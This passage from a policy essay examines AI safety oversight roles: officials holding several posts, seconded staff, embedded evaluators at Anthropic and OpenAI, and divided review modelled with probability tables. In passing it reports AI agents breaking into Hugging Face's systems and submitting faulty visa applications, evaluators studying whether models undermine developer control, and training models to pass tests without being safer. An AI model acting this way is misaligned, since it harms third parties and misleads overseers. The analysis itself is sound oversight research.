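The best support for the objection about influence comes from younger companies. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013) that busy directors were common at companies that had recently gone public, and benefited them. These companies' managers had little experience of public markets, and a well-connected director could give them advice and introductions, which established companies needed less. A government testing institute that is only a few years old may resemble the young companies, and gain more than an older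 regulator would from a senior person with a second post elsewhere in government.

These studies together make it likely that overcommitment weakens monitoring, at least in mature organisations. The size of the effect does not apply to AI, because outside directors already work part-time and a third or fourth seat takes a modest number of days each year. A head of safety who takes on a second senior post could lose half her working week to it.

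### Compliance officers and chief AI officers

US investment advisers must appoint a chief compliance officer, who checks that the firm follows securities law. The job need not be full time, and in small firms it often isn't. In November 2020 the examinations office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a list of common failings, *Investment Adviser Compliance Programs*. Its examiners had met officers with numerous other duties, at the same firm or elsewhere, who did not appear to spend enough time on compliance. Some lacked the time even to learn the law they were supposed to apply. The office accepted that compliance officers may have several jobs, but objected when they left compliance work undone.

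According to a 2015 SEC settlement, the compliance officer of Pekin Singer Strauss, an investment adviser in Chicago, could spend only 10 to 20 per cent of his time on compliance and told the firm's president that he needed help. The firm did not complete its annual compliance reviews on time for 2009 and 2010. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The reviews had a legal deadline, so a lack of time can delay even work that someone is waiting for. The officer's request for help suggests that he was short of time rather than reluctant to find problems.

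Examiners saw influence suffer as well as output. In 2015 the same SEC office reported on nearly 20 advisers and funds that had hired outsiders as compliance officers, some of whom served many firms. Officers who rarely visited a firm had little visibility there and, apparently as a result, little authority to change what it did. This is a problem for the argument that a second post brings influence, because a post elsewhere may raise someone's standing at one organization while her absence lowers it at the other.

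None of this shows how often a second job leads to neglect. Examiners choose many firms because they expect to find problems, and the SEC's lists describe failings without giving the number of part-time officers who did the job well.

The US government has many dual-assigned officers. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and allowed them to choose an existing chief information, data or technology officer who had enough expertise in AI. Many did, including the Department of Homeland Security, which first gave the job to its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, and NASA, which chose its chief data officer, David Salvagnini. The Trump administration kept the post in April 2025, but described its holders as "change agents and AI advocates". Beth Puchek's appointment at the Consumer Product Safety Commission follows the same pattern.

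These officers oversee how their own agencies use AI, not what frontier developers build. Under the 2025 rules, they can waive safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit. Examining a waiver request properly takes much longer than approving it. A chief data officer has relevant knowledge because most of these systems depend on the agency's data. But she is also responsible for getting those data used, so holding both posts may involve some conflict of duties as well as a shortage of time.

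Audits do not show which effect is larger. In January 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but needed to do more to ensure that it used AI appropriately. The rules were less than a year old, and a department with a full-time officer could easily have had the same gaps.

### Jade Leung at the institute and in Downing Street

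In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser while she was also chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute, and answer directly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The government did not announce how much of her week she would spend on each post.

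She already had a demanding job. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. Its director, Adam Beaumont, was interim, so one of its two most senior managers was temporary and the other worked part of the week elsewhere. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, could probably cover some of her technical work, but they were less able to replace her in dealings with ministers.

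The second post let Leung tell the Prime Minister herself if the institute found a dangerous capability. The institute needed this because it tests companies' models by agreement and influences the companies mainly through advice, so an official who finds such a capability depends on ministers taking her seriously. A messenger might not have done this as well as Leung, who had helped to build the tests.

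But she did not spend all her time in Downing Street on safety. When she left, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Both may have been worthwhile, but neither helps to test a model. Growth Zones also depend on investment from the AI industry, so her posts were not perfectly compatible.

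Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026, after a little over 13 months. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives the reason as "personal circumstances" and calls the posts "full-time roles". If each post needed someone full time, half of the work fell to other people or went undone. The phrase may equally mean that she worked full time across the two. Nothing in the announcement suggests that overwork made her leave, and her departure is not evidence that the arrangement failed. It would be better to check whether the institute finished fewer tests during those 13 months, or finished them later, than expected for its staffing.

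On 22 October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was still looking for an adviser to take over in Downing Street. The new adviser would cover AI's effects on jobs, its use in public services and the most advanced models, which is easily enough work for a full-time post.

Leung now has three lighter posts. She is vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the AI Taskforce that the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) launched in July, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The institute still has a route to the Prime Minister. On 30 November it published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. A letter gives weaker access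 than an office in the same building, but it takes much less of a senior person's time.

### Jay Clayton's three posts

Jay Clayton became US director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026. Two months later President Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported on 23 November that he would run the White House cyber office as well.

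The force only partly fits the definition of an oversight role. It has 120 days to send recommendations to the president, and Clayton's priority is a system for companies to report AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It can report to the top of the government, but the announcement gave it no power to stop a release. Clayton has still given instructions to companies. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, he said the government had "immediately" told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

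His intelligence post strengthens his position in such cases. He oversees 18 agencies, including the National Security Agency, which helps assess advanced models. A company is also more likely to return a call from the president's chief intelligence adviser than from the head of a new task force. The cyber post could help too, since several of the year's worst AI incidents involved models breaking into computer systems. One person can now coordinate the response without negotiating between two offices.

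But all three posts need attention at once. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, citing the New York Times, describes Clayton dismissing and reassigning intelligence officials and cancelling his predecessors' projects. He has installed a new chief operating officer, who may take on some of this work. His principal deputy was reportedly looking for another job, though the office denied it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*, he took over the cyber office after a month in which technical failures disrupted airlines, banks and air traffic communications.

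Clayton would also need more time than a specialist to judge a dispute over a model's test results. He is a lawyer who once chaired the SEC, and ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) says he has "no background in the tech industry". That slightly understates his experience, because he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

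Trump's announcement named three other leaders of the force: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Sharing the work should help, but each already runs a large organisation. If all four leaders gave the force one day a week, together they would equal less than one full-time leader. Most of the work would then depend on staff, and on whether they had other jobs too.

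Kirsten Davies, Clayton's nominated successor in the cyber office, will serve as his senior adviser there. She is also the Pentagon's chief information officer, and a White House official did not tell MeriTalk whether she would leave that job while she waited for Senate confirmation. The White House had not set a date for sending her nomination to the Senate, so it was unclear how long Clayton would need to cover the post.

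The reports of Clayton's appointments do not give the hours he spends on each, but the dates give some idea of the pressure on him. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, and he took on the cyber office with 70 days left. He will probably meet that deadline, or come close, because the president is waiting for the result. Work without a deadline is most at risk, such as checking whether companies keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House in September.

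Some doubts about Clayton's oversight would remain even if he had more time. He told CNBC in September that pausing AI development was not a good strategy, KUNR reported. The force's first stated task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a full-time head would have the same instructions.

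## Seconded staff and loyalty to the home employer

A secondee normally works full time for her host, so she has more time for the role than someone who holds two posts. But she expects to return to her home employer, which may care what she finds. Suppose a frontier developer lends an engineer to a government testing institute for a year and will decide on her promotion when she returns. She has a reason to be lenient if the institute asks her to test the developer's next model, and a reason to be harsh if it asks her to test a competitor's.

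How serious the worry is depends on the home employer. A university that lends a computer scientist to the same institute gains nothing from a model's release, unless the developer funds her laboratory.

### How a secondment works

Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies may take staff on secondment from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, and may extend the secondment for two more. Private companies cannot take part. A seconded scientist can stay on her university's payroll while the agency directs her daily work, and the two employers negotiate how much of her salary the agency repays. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to her, so she generally may not work on matters that would affect her university's finances.

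The home and host employers can share a secondee's pay more easily than her appraisal, because the home employer may know her work only from the host's report. If the host praises her for finding serious faults in the home employer's model, that may not help her when she is appraised there.

A contract can forbid a seconded employee to take test results back to her company, but she will still know which tests the institute trusts most. Her company could use that knowledge to train models that do well on those tests without being safer. She could also use it harmlessly, for example to teach her colleagues to test more carefully, and it is difficult to allow one use while preventing the other.

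Public bodies accept these risks mainly because expertise is scarce. Few people know how to test an advanced model, and many of them work for developers at salaries that governments can't match. A secondee also knows where a company keeps its records, and may question habits that the institute's permanent staff no longer notice.

Much of this knowledge leaves with her. If she needs three months to learn the work and one month to hand it over, a one-year secondment gives the institute eight months of full output, or 67 per cent of her time. A three-year secondment gives it 32 months, or 89 per cent. Longer secondments are therefore more productive and may also loosen her tie to the home employer, but the company is less likely to agree to them.

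### Auditors who will work for the people they audit

Internal audit offers evidence on how a person's next job affects her judgement. Internal auditors check their own company's accounts and controls. Many companies use the department to train future managers, who spend a few years there and then move to another part of the business, sometimes one they have audited. Like secondees, these auditors have to assess people who may soon have power over their careers, although one company employs them throughout.

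In *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (2011), William Messier and colleagues found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit to train managers. In an accompanying experiment, outside auditors rated internal auditors in such departments as less objective, but no less competent. This is consistent with the higher fees, because outside auditors who trust the internal work less have to do more of their own. However, the fees reflect only the outside auditors' distrust, which could be mistaken.

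Two later studies suggest it has some basis. In an experiment, Anna Rose and colleagues (2013) found that experienced internal auditors were more willing to side with management when their department served as a training ground. Margaret Christ and colleagues examined companies' accounts in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (2015) and found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated staff through internal audit. Controls such as close supervision and an effective board audit committee could offset the harm.

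The cause of the poorer reporting is less clear. Rotating auditors have divided loyalties, but they are also less experienced, and a company that uses audit to train staff may be less careful with its accounts in other ways. Supervision could help with both inexperience and bias. A secondee in AI safety would usually be an expert already, so only the evidence about loyalty is directly relevant.

A future employer can also make an overseer stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases. On the whole, the results fitted the theory that lawyers enforce the law more aggressively to show private firms their skill. But a law firm that defends companies wants lawyers who can win hard cases, whereas a developer that will take its own engineer back has less reason to reward her for delaying its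 product.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

American aviation goes further than secondment, because manufacturers' own employees do part of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lacks the staff to check every component. The law allows it to delegate some checks. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who dealt directly with the agency. In 2005 the FAA introduced a system, which it extended to Boeing in 2009, in which the manufacturer runs a certification unit and chooses its members.

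This system gives the regulator's authority to people who stay where they are, rather than moving them to a new workplace as a secondment would. A unit member at Boeing works in a Boeing building, draws a Boeing salary, and approves her own colleagues' designs. She has no host to direct her daily work and no time away from the company in which to develop another loyalty. The arrangement is therefore an unusually severe test of the worry that staff will remain loyal to their home employer.

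The US Federal Aviation Administration's practice of delegating certification work to Boeing employees came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international group of aviation regulators, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work during the aircraft's certification.

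In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the unit members who replied, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The staff also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several unit members knew of this, but the staff found no evidence that the FAA heard of it.

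Pressure was only one of the problems. Boeing's engineers had assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within seconds, and the FAA did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. A more independent unit could have made the same mistake about pilots. A committee that advised the transportation secretary in January 2020 thought delegation was basically sound and should continue, because the regulator could not replace the manufacturers' expertise.

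Congress kept delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each person whom a maker of large airliners selects for its unit. The law also makes it illegal for the company's supervisors to interfere with unit members' work, and the company must let members talk to FAA staff. Boeing also changed how it managed its unit.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. Secondments carry the same risk, because a company that gives a person a new supervisor and legal protection for her decisions can still punish her for them as long as it sets her pay and can dismiss her.

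### National officials in Brussels

True secondees seem less loyal to their home employers than this suggests. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, borrows officials from national governments as "seconded national experts". Their governments keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2008, a secondment normally lasts up to four years in total. The experts must act solely in the Commission's interests, and they may not take instructions from home or commit the Commission to anything on their own.

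Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol studied these experts in *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008) and found little sign that they acted as agents of their governments. The experts mostly acted as members of their Commission department, as specialists in their subject and, to some extent, as Europeans. A fisheries expert, for example, works with the Commission's fisheries staff every day and takes her work from its managers, while the ministry that pays her may barely follow what she does.

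The evidence comes largely from the experts' own accounts, and few would admit to favoring their home ministry. Most of their work also matters little to the ministry's budget or survival. An engineer on loan from an AI company could be testing a product worth billions of dollars to her employer, and the company would follow her work much more closely. The study is better evidence about loans between public bodies, where the home employer usually has less at stake.

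### Adam Beaumont and GCHQ

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute from autumn 2025 to August 2026. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had been promoted to an interim post in the institute's parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. When Henry de Zoete took over, Beaumont returned to a previous position at GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported.

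Beaumont was an acting holder, but whether he was also a secondee is unknown. Neither report calls the move a secondment, and his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says only that he was "previously" at GCHQ. His return would fit either a right to go back or a transfer followed by a fresh appointment. British officials tend to call a temporary move between departments a loan and to keep "secondment" for moves in and out of government.

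If Beaumont did expect to return to GCHQ, the usual worry about a home employer applies only weakly, because GCHQ does not sell AI models and gains nothing from an early release. But an intelligence agency may want to keep a model's ability to break into computers secret, either to protect the country or to use that ability itself, while an institute that informs the public may want to publish it. A director with a future at GCHQ could therefore lean towards secrecy without favouring any company. There is no public evidence that Beaumont did.

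His background also had clear benefits, as he had run an AI research laboratory and managed responses to terrorist incidents. Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen the institute's work with the intelligence agencies. The institute thanked him for guiding it through rapid growth. An interim leader with a job to return to also needs the permanent post less, so may be under less pressure than a candidate for promotion.

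More staff may move between government AI testing institutes. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would exchange staff. An American tester in London could bring useful methods, but she might hesitate to report a finding that embarrassed her government or an American company it supports.

### Inspectors who stay too long

Someone who works for months inside the organisation she checks may become loyal to it, even if another organisation employs her. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The commission employs, pays and appraises them, and does not lend them to the plant. But they live nearby, see the plant's managers every day and may come to share the managers' view of which faults are serious.

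The commission therefore normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. It also forbids inspectors to own shares in the companies they inspect, and sends supervisors and other inspectors to check that they remain objective. The seven-year limit means losing some expertise, since an inspector who has learned one plant's pumps and valves has to start again at another. Inspectors still have plenty of time to use that knowledge, but there is little direct evidence that seven years is the right length.

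Experience in banking suggests familiarity can develop much sooner. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also stationed supervisors inside large banks, and after the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One person he interviewed had seen this start within three weeks. If that is typical, rotation every few years comes too late, and a more useful safeguard is a colleague outside the bank who regularly questions the supervisor's conclusions.

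### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began a similar experiment in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon pledged to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" work in the developer's offices but remain employed by outside organisations, most of them non-profits.

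Outside evaluators stationed at an AI developer resemble secondees, but they are there to examine the developer rather than to work for it. Their loyalty to the home employer protects their independence, because that employer wants a credible report. However, they may grow too close to the developer, as a resident inspector might, or their home employer may come to depend on the developer.

The best argument for embedding outside testers is that it lets them test models earlier in development. They used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the one behind July's attack on the website Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because such problems arose much earlier. Apollo Research, a testing organisation,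 hoped to do this work and so had an interest in the conclusion, but the chronology supports it.

Embedding also gives evaluators more rights than they used to have. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of advanced models, did some of the first outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said nobody should regard these tests as audits. The work was confidential, and METR had no right to disclose its findings and no formal expectation that they would affect a release.

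On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner for embedded evaluation, an odd choice for an independent check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

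The agreement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR was then the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

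OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, and their terms vary a good deal. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Evaluator | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; limited redactions |
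| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study planned | Checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
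| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including an unreleased one, and selected tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; redactions elsewhere |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' inner workings to monitor and correct training | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

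Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, openly acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access differs from Altman's pledge and is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

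Goodfire's work hardly counts as outside oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work for OpenAI and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite such credible partners, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

### Whom the evaluators may talk to

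A large part of an employee's knowledge comes from other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI lets assessors see material that outsiders rarely get, including source code and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read internal messages.

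Apollo's team can speak freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks her manager has hidden a bad test result is unlikely to want OpenAI to know she has contacted Apollo. By contrast, the law on aircraft certification stops the manufacturer from forbidding unit members to talk to the regulator.

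OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some caution is reasonable, because staff know trade secrets unrelated to safety. But the company could protect those by limiting what evaluators publish, without deciding which employees they may hear from.

Three dismissals at OpenAI have probably made staff more reluctant to talk. OpenAI said the three safety employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders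 cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear could limit what evaluators learn, even if the dismissals were justified.

### What they may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's terms with METR ten days later were much looser than those the sources described.

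A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can remove. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose the fact that material had been redacted. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

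Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. This is a serious argument for withholding that particular evidence. But withholding it also means readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

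McCandlish said that the study was separate from the embedded programme, whose terms are narrower. Those terms allow redactions for matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's design. The causes of faster research do not obviously fit these categories, although the published lists may be incomplete. METR's first embedded reports on Anthropic will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

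At OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show it, but if the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers may learn only that the company declined to confirm something.

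Transluce's terms prevent it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings unredacted, and Transluce can take disputes there too. Because Transluce can report above the managers it is assessing, its staff have an oversight role even though the public will see only part of their work.

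### The wish to be invited back

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what assessors can examine and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published agreements support this objection. An assessor that wants a longer or deeper engagement has to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. This is a little like being an acting inspector who hopes for the permanent job, except that the assessor may have to win the company's approval again every few months.

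METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, have acknowledged a related pressure. In August they went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, planning to stay two days but eventually spending six there over three visits. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They wanted other developers to allow such investigations too, so the pressure would have existed even if neither group cared about its own future access.

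An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who selects and pays auditors can make their reports much more honest. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported falsely that a plant met the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a reform in a sample of 473 plants. For plants in the reformed group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

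The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Transluce's refusal of OpenAI's money resembles one part of the reform, but OpenAI still chose Transluce and approves its staff. The evaluators also have reputations to protect, and reputation may matter more to a research group than to a little-known pollution auditor.

The developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that they had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a strict rule could force it to keep two separate teams. Separate teams would protect secrets, but they would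 occupy more of the few people who can do the work and prevent any one of them from comparing the two companies.

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may not achieve much if the findings have little effect on a developer's decisions. The evaluators' influence depends on whether executives, boards, governments or the public act on their reports. The OpenAI pilots will take time to produce evidence of whether this happens, since Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027 and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into about March.

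## Oversight duties divided among several people

OpenAI's four outside assessors each study a different part of its safety work, and none of their published assignments covers the whole. Companies often divide oversight of a model among their own staff in a similar way. If the model causes harm, each group may truthfully say someone else had the information or authority to prevent it.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson preferred to look at what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected two common alternatives. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole organisation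 treats the official who objected the same as the one who ignored her.

His approach suits an investigator who arrives after a disaster, but oversight is concerned with what people do beforehand. A reviewer who expects to answer for a missed fault has a reason to look for it. If she shares the role, she can expect less of the blame and may assume that a colleague is looking. The dullest and least popular checks are the most likely to be left undone.

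Defenders of divided roles reply that several people catch more errors than one, and that the work continues when one of them leaves. Sharing the role can also protect its independence, because an executive who wants a favourable answer has to win over or replace several people.

### What three reviewers catch

If three reviewers work independently and each catches 70 per cent of a model's faults, all three will miss the same fault only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). A single reviewer would miss 30 per cent of the faults, about eleven times as many.

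This result holds only if all three check everything, try as hard as they would alone, and make unrelated mistakes. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

| Arrangement | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 70% | 30% |
| Three independent reviewers, who each check everything and catch 70% | 2.7% |
| The same three, but each catches only 50% because she relies on the others | 12.5% |
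| The same three, using shared tests that cannot reveal 20% of faults | 20.2% |
| Three reviewers with separate areas, and 10% of faults in nobody's area | 37% |

Three reviewers who check the same work can each put in much less effort and still catch more faults together than one reviewer working alone. They lose this advantage only when each catches about 33 per cent of the faults or fewer, which is less than half of what she would catch alone.

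Shared blind spots are harder to overcome. In the fourth row, each reviewer catches 87.5 per cent of the faults that the tests can reveal, or 70 per cent of all faults. Together they catch almost all of the faults that the tests can reveal, but none of the others. A tenth reviewer with the same tests would add practically nothing, but one with a different test might add a lot.

The last row has no duplication, because at most one person looks for each fault. The reviewers miss 30 per cent of the faults in their areas and all of the 10 per cent outside them, so they miss 0.9 × 30 + 10 = 37 per cent in total. Specialists may be better at their own subjects, but each would have to catch 78 per cent of the faults in her area to match one generalist who checks everything at 70 per cent. Dividing the role therefore brings the benefit of extra reviewers only where their work overlaps.

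Catching a fault also achieves little unless the organisation acts on it. Suppose each reviewer would delay 70 per cent of dangerous models and mistakenly delay 10 per cent of safe ones. The outcome depends heavily on how many reviewers have to agree.

| Who can delay a release | Dangerous models delayed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
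| Any two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 34.3% | 0.1% |

A committee that needs consensus to delay a model stops half as many dangerous models as a single reviewer would. If it needs consensus to release a model instead, any member can delay it, and the committee stops nearly all the dangerous models but also delays many safe ones.

### When nobody has to do the check

Reviewers may also skip a check because each hopes another will do it. Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose a tedious check takes one unit of effort, and every reviewer loses the equivalent of four units if nobody does it. A lone reviewer will do the check, because one is less than four. Several reviewers who cannot see what the others are doing may each choose at random whether to do it.

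Let *q* be the probability that any one of them skips the check, and *n* the number of reviewers. A reviewer who skips it suffers only if the other *n* − 1 skip it too, so her expected loss is 4*q*^(*n*−1). She is indifferent between doing the check and skipping it when that loss equals the effort of doing it:

1 = 4*q*^(*n*−1)

With three reviewers, *q*² is 1/4, so the probability *q* that each reviewer skips the check is 1/2. The probability that all three skip it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. With two reviewers the figure is 6.25 per cent, and with ten it is about 21 per cent, so adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody does the check. Assigning the check to one reviewer gives that person the same incentive to do it as a lone reviewer has.

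For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then hear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85 per cent reported it before the voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were.

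If real groups had acted independently at those rates, the chance of at least one report would have been about 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five, so the extra listeners would have made almost no difference. Colleagues who meet every day can do better than strangers on an intercom because they can ask who is doing a check, so a check is most likely to be missed when nobody thinks to mention it.

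### OpenAI's Preparedness team

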